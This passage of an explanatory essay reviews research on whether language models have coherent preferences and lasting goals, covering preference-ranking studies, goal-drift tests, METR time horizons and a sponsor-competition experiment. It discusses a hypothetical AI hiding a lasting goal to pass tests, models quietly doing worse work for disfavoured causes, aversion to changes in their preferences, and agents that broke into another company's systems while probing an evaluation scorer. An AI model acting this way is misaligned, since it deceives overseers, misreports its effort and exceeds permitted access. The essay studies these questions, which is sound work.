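Grace's argument about pressure toward coherence would predict this sort of pattern, but other causes could also produce a consistent ranking. Mazeika and colleagues suspected that larger models have similar utilities because their training data overlaps. A model could learn from people's writing which outcomes people generally consider better, and it would then answer consistently without working toward any of those outcomes.

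Later studies also found the rankings less stable than they had seemed. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to make similar choices while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad ordering of 50 outcomes stayed the same, but the rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. A change of that size would turn a rate of ten lives for one into about 25 for one, or about four for one.

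In a separate test, the researchers had each model rank countries on six qualities in several settings, then compared the rankings between every pair of settings, which gave 60 comparisons per model. The rankings differed significantly in 15 comparisons for the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, and in 33 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most of the five models. So greater capability, which brought more consistent answers within one setting, may also bring larger differences between settings, although five models are too few to establish a trend.

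A defender of Mazeika and colleagues could say that a good writer adjusts to the audience, and that a model writing a stranger's video script is partly speaking for the stranger. This is fair, but the neutral question is also just one setting, and nobody has shown that it reveals the model's real values. GPT-2's outlook also changed with its prompt, and the newer models may differ from it mainly in having a steady default outlook.

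*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) challenges the assumption that a model has one true preference ranking obscured by noise. If that were so, the model's contradictions should be random. The study found that they have a structure that sampling noise alone does not explain, even when the prompt and the order of the options stay fixed. As the title suggests, several rankings may predict a model's choices better than one.

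### Can agents stay on a task?

Researchers have also tested whether agents keep pursuing an assigned goal, which even an agent with inconsistent preferences might do. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in their opening instructions, then exposed them to competing objectives. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra supporting software, followed its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. Drift went with a growing tendency to repeat patterns from earlier in the text, the kind of failure one would expect from a text predictor that is reading a lot of its own output.

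In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) measured how fully models use their abilities to reach an assigned goal. They tested each skill a task requires and used the results to estimate how well the model could do on the whole task. If the estimate is 80 and the model scores 60, it is not using all its ability. This comparison distinguishes a model that can't do something from one that doesn't try hard enough or gives up too soon. Most models scored below their estimates, and encouraging them in the prompt helped only moderately.

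METR, an organization that measures what AI agents can do, tracks each model's 50% time horizon. This is the length of the tasks the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need to do them. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 from 2023, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024.

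METR has warned against reading these numbers too precisely. A correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The strongest models have reached that range, so the chart no longer clearly shows how fast they are improving.

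Longer horizons are reasonable evidence that agents have become better at staying on a task. Long software tasks usually have many steps that depend on one another, and an agent that kept forgetting its purpose would rarely finish them. But a five-hour horizon does not mean that a model works for five hours without losing its way, since a task may take people a long time because it requires a lot of reading or typing, which a model does quickly.

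This evidence is compatible with the finding of Hägele and colleagues that errors become more random as tasks lengthen, because METR measures how often models succeed, not how they fail. In the example, agent C fails less often than agent B, but a larger share of its failures are random.

### Goals that outlast a task

An AI hiding a lasting goal might do well on most of these measures. The table shows how it would probably score if it could tell that people were testing it.

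| Measure | Property measured | Likely result for an AI hiding a lasting goal |
|---|---|---|
| Error-incoherence (Hägele and colleagues) | Consistency of errors over repeated attempts | High, because it would avoid deliberate errors and make only honest ones |
| Choices between outcomes (Mazeika and colleagues) | Consistency of answers to different questions | A consistent and reassuring ranking |
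| Goal drift and goal-directedness (Arike and colleagues, Everitt and colleagues) | Persistence with an assigned goal | Little drift, because doing the job well would earn trust |
| Time horizon (METR) | Ability to finish long tasks | Long, unless it concealed its ability |

These measures of coherence don't distinguish a hypothetical schemer from a harmless, very capable AI, because the two could produce nearly the same results. They are more informative about today's models. A model that often loses track of an assigned goal, or whose priorities change with the writing task, would have difficulty carrying out a secret plan across many separate conversations.

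Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, came closer to testing for goals beyond the task. They repeated the earlier preference questions with seven models, and the fitted rankings predicted about 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. Then they had each model write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. They told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which was sometimes near the top of that model's own ranking and sometimes near the bottom.

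If the models cared about these outcomes, they should have worked harder for the ones they preferred. The judges were language models that did not see the promises. They picked the entry written for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers urged the models to do their best, the judges preferred the result 76.8% of the time, so the models were able to write better.

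The models may not have believed the sponsor was real, or they may have learned to do a writing task equally well whoever benefits. But their entries were worse when winning would fund something harmful, losing to entries with no sponsor about 60% of the time. This could come from training to avoid helping with harm. A model that quietly does worse work for a cause it has learned to reject is worth watching, even if this habit does not amount to a long-term plan.

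Mazeika and colleagues also described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes would reverse, and measured how much the model disliked them. Larger models were more opposed to changes in their strongest preferences. A system with lasting goals would also oppose such changes, because its changed successor might not pursue those goals. But the models only chose between written descriptions, and the researchers said that their results do not show present-day models actively resisting changes to their preferences.

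Behavior in longer and less controlled settings would be better evidence, but it can be hard to interpret. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during a security evaluation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), the agents seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. That suggests an aim tied to the evaluation, but it doesn't establish an aim that would have lasted beyond it.
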